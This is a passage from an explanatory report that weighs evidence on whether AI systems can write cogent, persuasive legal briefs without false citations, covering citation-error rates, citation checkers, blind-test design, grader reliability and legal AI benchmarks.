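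| False citations in the draft | 30 citations, no checker | 30 citations, with checker | 87 citations, no checker | 87 citations, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (GPT-4o) | 69% | 98% | 34% | 93% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 13% | 88% | 0.3% | 69% |

For a 95% chance that a 30-citation brief has no false citations, the false-citation rate must be about 0.17%, or one in 585. For a 95% chance that twenty such briefs all have none, it must be about one in 11,700.

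The checked figures depend on r. With GPT-5's perfect score, every brief would be clean. But the ChatGPT rates include mismatched names, and Opus 4.8 caught only 83.8% of those. If all of GPT-5.1's false citations were mismatches, the 88% in the table would fall to 73%. Cases that a model really invents may also be harder to catch than the planted ones, which would lower all the checked figures.

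The assumption of independence is probably wrong too, since false citations seem to cluster. The *Mata* filing alone had six invented cases. At GPT-5.1's rate, a 30-citation brief contains about two false citations on average. If they always came in groups of six, 67% of briefs would be clean without a checker, instead of the 13% expected under independence. But clustering also makes a short test less reliable, because a system might produce twenty clean briefs on familiar federal law and then fail repeatedly on the law of a small state. The checker may well struggle with the same obscure cases, in which case r would be lowest where false citations are most common.

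A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty with a rule that removes any citation whose name and number do not match a database record. Invented cases would then get through only if the database or the matching software was faulty. With CourtListener, the rule would delete roughly one genuine citation in ten, including some that the argument might need. With a commercial database that has fuller coverage, it should delete fewer. With either database, the model could still cite a real case for something the court never decided.

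## Can AI write a brief that is cogent and persuasive?

To meet the bet's wording, a brief that cites only real cases must also be "cogent" and "persuasive", which are different qualities. A cogent brief reasons soundly from the facts and the governing law, while a persuasive one convinces the judge. The brief in *Lacey* nearly persuaded an experienced judge with cases that did not exist, and many sound briefs fail to persuade because the client has a weak case.

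Cogency is easier to test than persuasiveness, because a grader can check whether a brief finds the right rule, applies it to the facts and answers the other side's best point. Persuasiveness depends more on the reader. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it may vary with the judge and the opposing party.

### Why winning proves little

In June 2026 the law firm Garfield AI won a trial against an opponent who had a solicitor and a barrister, according to Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026). *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reports that no lawyer oversaw the pre-trial work. Running a case this way is impressive, but the win is weak evidence that AI can argue well in writing, because the client may have had the better claim.

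Win rates have the same problem on a larger scale. If two equally good writers argue every case against each other, each will win about half the time, however good or bad they are. A firm can also raise its win rate by turning away hard cases. And a losing brief may still have been effective. According to an article on Xira about briefs by leading law firms, some losing briefs changed how the court described the issues.

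### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give experienced litigators and an AI system the same case file and have them write briefs for the same side. Judges or other litigators would then compare the briefs without knowing who wrote which. Some of the briefs should argue the weaker side, since much of the skill in writing a persuasive brief is handling facts that hurt the client.

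It is very important to hide from evaluators whether a human or an AI wrote a brief, because knowing can affect their judgment. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), researchers showed 75 lawyers and law students legal documents labelled as the work of a human or an AI system. Asked which was more correct, 35 people chose the document with the human label, seven chose the one with the AI label, and 33 had no preference.

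Moot court competitions, in which law students argue a hypothetical case, already use most of this design. Teams generally submit their briefs anonymously, according to *Teaching Written Advocacy in the Digital Age*. An organiser could add AI-written briefs to the submissions, but they would then be compared with students' briefs.

The test would also need several graders per brief, because legal experts often disagree about quality. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, includes a German study in which the reliability of a single grader was 0.63, where 1 means perfect agreement. Three examiners marking Thai bar exam essays managed only 0.36. If one grader has reliability r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

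k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reaching about 0.84 would take three graders as consistent as the German ones, or about nine as inconsistent as the Thai examiners.

A test also needs roughly 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference for one side. At two hours per pair of briefs, grading would take 400 hours of highly paid people's time, even with only one grader per pair. This probably helps explain why nobody seems to have published such a test.

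The bet asks for a cogent, persuasive brief, which need not be better than a good litigator's. If experienced judges preferred the AI brief to the litigator's 40% of the time, that would be strong evidence for Brundage's side.

### Trials with law students

The randomised trials closest to this task measured how much AI helped law students with assignments shorter than a brief. In the first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had 59 students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Graders did not know who had used it. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

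A second trial, with the 127 students mentioned earlier, had better results. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), each student did two of six tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The researchers graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). AI improved quality on four of the six tasks. The tools did particularly well on analysing complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, and on drafting persuasive letters.

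A persuasive letter is the closest task to a brief in any of these trials, because it argues for one side and has to use the facts well. But it is usually much shorter, and no judge will check its argument against an opponent's reply.

In a follow-up with about 100 students, AI raised overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students had to synthesise legal materials, apply rules and revise their analysis. The three trials used different tasks, so their gains aren't directly comparable, but the rise is about what one would expect from better models.

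All three studies compare students who have AI with students who don't, so they don't show how well AI writes alone. A second-year student's work could improve a lot and still be much worse than a competent litigator's. The studies are better evidence that AI helps with legal analysis than that it can produce a finished brief.

### Blind comparisons with professors and lawyers

The best blind comparison for AI working alone comes from teaching. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026), 16 American professors of contract law answered the kind of questions that students ask after class. They then compared 2,918 pairs of answers blind, choosing the one they would rather give a student. When one answer came from AI and the other from a colleague, they chose AI about 75% of the time. All 16 chose AI more often than not, and the best-rated professor's answers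 were rated only about as highly as AI's. The professors flagged 12% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, against 3.5% of the AI answers.

The results on hypotheticals are the most relevant to cogency. Answering a hypothetical requires applying the law to new facts, not just reciting a rule, and more than one conclusion is often defensible. AI won about 74% of those comparisons, nearly the same as on questions that mostly test memory.

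However, the conditions favored AI. The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than about three minutes on each answer and to do no research. Professors working under those limits are a poor proxy for a litigator with two weeks and a research subscription, and a time limit hardly handicaps a language model. The answers were also short. The middle half of the professors' sample answers, which set the target length for the AI, ran to between 50 and 108 words. Good answers of that length don't show that AI can sustain an argument for thirty pages.

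However, the professors judged Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM in August 2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. NotebookLM could consult the course textbook but did no better than plain Gemini, so retrieval doesn't automatically improve a brief's argument, though it may be essential for the citations.

The October 2025 edition of *VLAIR*, a series of reports by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared AI products with practising lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Accuracy made up half the score, and the rest depended on whether the answer was well supported and suited the reader. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, reports that the lawyers, who could use ordinary legal search tools, scored 69%. ChatGPT scored 74%, and three specialist products, Midpage, Alexi and Counsel Stack, scored 76% to 78%.

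The best-known legal products are missing from those results. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). These omissions could make AI's lead look larger than it is across the market, but they hardly matter for the bet, which needs only one good system. The more serious limitation is that the results are for legal research. A research answer should tell a lawyer what the law is, including any that hurts the client's case, while a brief has to make the most of one side's position.

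Contract drafting is real legal work, but it is a more distant substitute for brief writing because a contract doesn't have to persuade a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced reliable first drafts 73.3% of the time, compared with 56.7% for human lawyers overall and 70% for the best individual lawyer, according to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025).

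### Litigation tasks and the newest models

Some benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, include parts of a brief. *BriefMe* (2025) has models summarise and complete arguments from briefs, and an AI judge scores the results from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the AI judge with human experts, but some of the humans gave such generic reasons that the researchers suspected them of using AI. *JudgmentBench* (2026) is closer to a litigator's daily work. Its tasks include drafting counterarguments to a brief for summary judgment, which asks a judge to decide a case without a trial, and outlining a reply brief. Unlike the professors' questions, these tasks require the writer to deal with an opponent, though the reply brief task requires only an outline.

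*LegalWorld* (2026) simulates a lawsuit from the first consultation to the trial. Every model did worse at courtroom advocacy than at drafting documents. Kimi-K2.5, for example, scored between 0.55 and 0.65 on advocacy and mostly around 0.7 to 0.85 on drafting. This is consistent with persuasion being the harder part. But the advocacy scores come from grading statements at trial for consistency, use of evidence and reasoning, so part of the gap may reflect how the researchers scored each skill.

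The newest models score well on legal reasoning, but there is little data on their legal writing. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. A Gemini model from February came fourth, so the test probably no longer separates the leading models well. The ranking predates Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

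A harder Vals AI test, Legal Research Bench, lets models search case law and the web for up to three hours. Lawyers wrote the questions, some on civil litigation, and listed the points each answer must contain, about nine on average. A model gets credit only if it covers every point. As *Thomson* (2026) explains, a partly correct legal answer can seem sound but omit something critical. If a model covered each point 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass about 63% of questions with nine points. A brief can fail in the same way, since one missed precedent or deadline may defeat an otherwise excellent argument.

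### What litigators say

Chris Kercher, a litigator at the large American firm Quinn Emanuel, told Kahn that "Claude Opus 3 writes better than most of my associates", the firm's junior lawyers. He said AI now writes the first drafts of legal memos, which are generally better than before, and associates check the facts and citations. Senior lawyers then work some of that material into briefs. Kercher also said AI finds new issues and strategies for him, but it takes experience to tell whether an argument will work with a particular judge.

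This is one person's account, and Kercher founded his firm's data and analytics group, so he may be keener on AI than most of his colleagues. His account is still notable because Claude Opus 3 dates from early 2024. If he is right about that model, later ones should have little trouble writing clear legal prose.

In *The brief on my desk is good* (2026), James Mixon, who manages attorneys at a California appeal court, describes a brief with tight reasoning and well-arranged cases, and says he can't tell whether a careful lawyer wrote it. He assumes AI can write a sound brief, and worries about lawyers who never learn to think by writing one. But he also says that the argument sometimes fails when he looks up the citations. This is his personal view, and he doesn't say how often he sees a brief this good or how often the argument fails.

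In *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (2026), veteran appellate lawyer Myron Moskovitz accepts that AI can produce well-researched and logically organized appeal briefs, but thinks experienced lawyers are still better at strategy, persuasion and anticipating how judges react as people. He has an interest in that conclusion, because three weeks earlier he had launched a coaching service for brief writers that puts human judgment ahead of AI, according to Daily Journal's *Veteran appellate lawyer launches AI-free brief coaching service* (2026). His concession about research and logic is therefore stronger evidence than his doubts about persuasion.

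### Poor tests, fluent prose and strategy

Guha and colleagues argue that the public knows very little about how well legal AI works. When a journal accepted their paper in October 2025, they knew of no public benchmark for drafting briefs. Expert graders are expensive, and vendors have reasons to choose tests on which their products score well. One vendor, Paxton AI, advertised more than 94% accuracy on a set of questions so easy that a program can get nearly all of them right just by checking which words appear.

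This is a good reason to distrust vendors' numbers, but a weak reason to think AI writes bad briefs. Newer benchmarks have begun to fill the gap, at least for parts of briefs. Neel Guha and Julian Nyarko, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the study of law professors, so they evidently think experts can judge AI's legal work when someone pays for a proper comparison.

Graders may also reward fluent writing, and AI graders seem especially prone to this. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked a written exam for a Polish legal appeals body. It roughly agreed with the human examiners about style, but it gave higher marks than they did for substance and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses they had found. A study outside law, *LitReview Arena* (2026), found that experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, while an AI judge strongly preferred AI-written ones.

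AI graders are more reliable when they grade against a checklist. *SoK* reports that on Legal Research Bench, they agreed with the majority of three attorneys at least as well as attorneys agreed with one another. So an AI grader could reasonably check whether a brief covers the required points, but its judgment of which brief is better shouldn't carry much weight.

Human graders may also overrate fluent answers. Salinas and colleagues found that longer answers won more often, though length and other measurable features of style explained only part of AI's lead. Those measures are fairly crude and would probably miss an answer that sounds wise but says little. Judges like good prose too. Advocate Magazine's *AI edits create a perfect final draft* quotes Murry Cohen, a Texas appeals judge, as saying that "good writing is rewarded so automatically that you don't even think about it." Fluency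 should therefore count towards a brief's persuasiveness, but not its cogency.

The hardest skill to test is judgment about facts and strategy. Even Thomson Reuters, which sells AI for writing briefs, stresses it. When the company launched Westlaw Brief Builder in August 2026, Colbert (2026) wrote in *A polished draft is not a legal argument* that a brief reflects decisions about which facts matter and which arguments are worth making. Most tests come with those decisions already made. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that benchmarks such as LegalBench measure reasoning on material that someone with legal skill has already prepared, though it accepts that their scores may be a reasonable guide when a lawyer is using the model.

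The bet is closer to that second situation, since a lawyer may tell the system what happened and what the client wants. But a trial record can run to thousands of pages, and much of the work of an appeal is finding the few that matter and deciding which arguments to drop. A test that supplied only a summary wouldn't measure this. Graders could see what the system had overlooked if it were given the whole record. Knowledge of a particular judge is harder to include, but it probably shouldn't be decisive, because human lawyers often write good briefs for judges they have never met.
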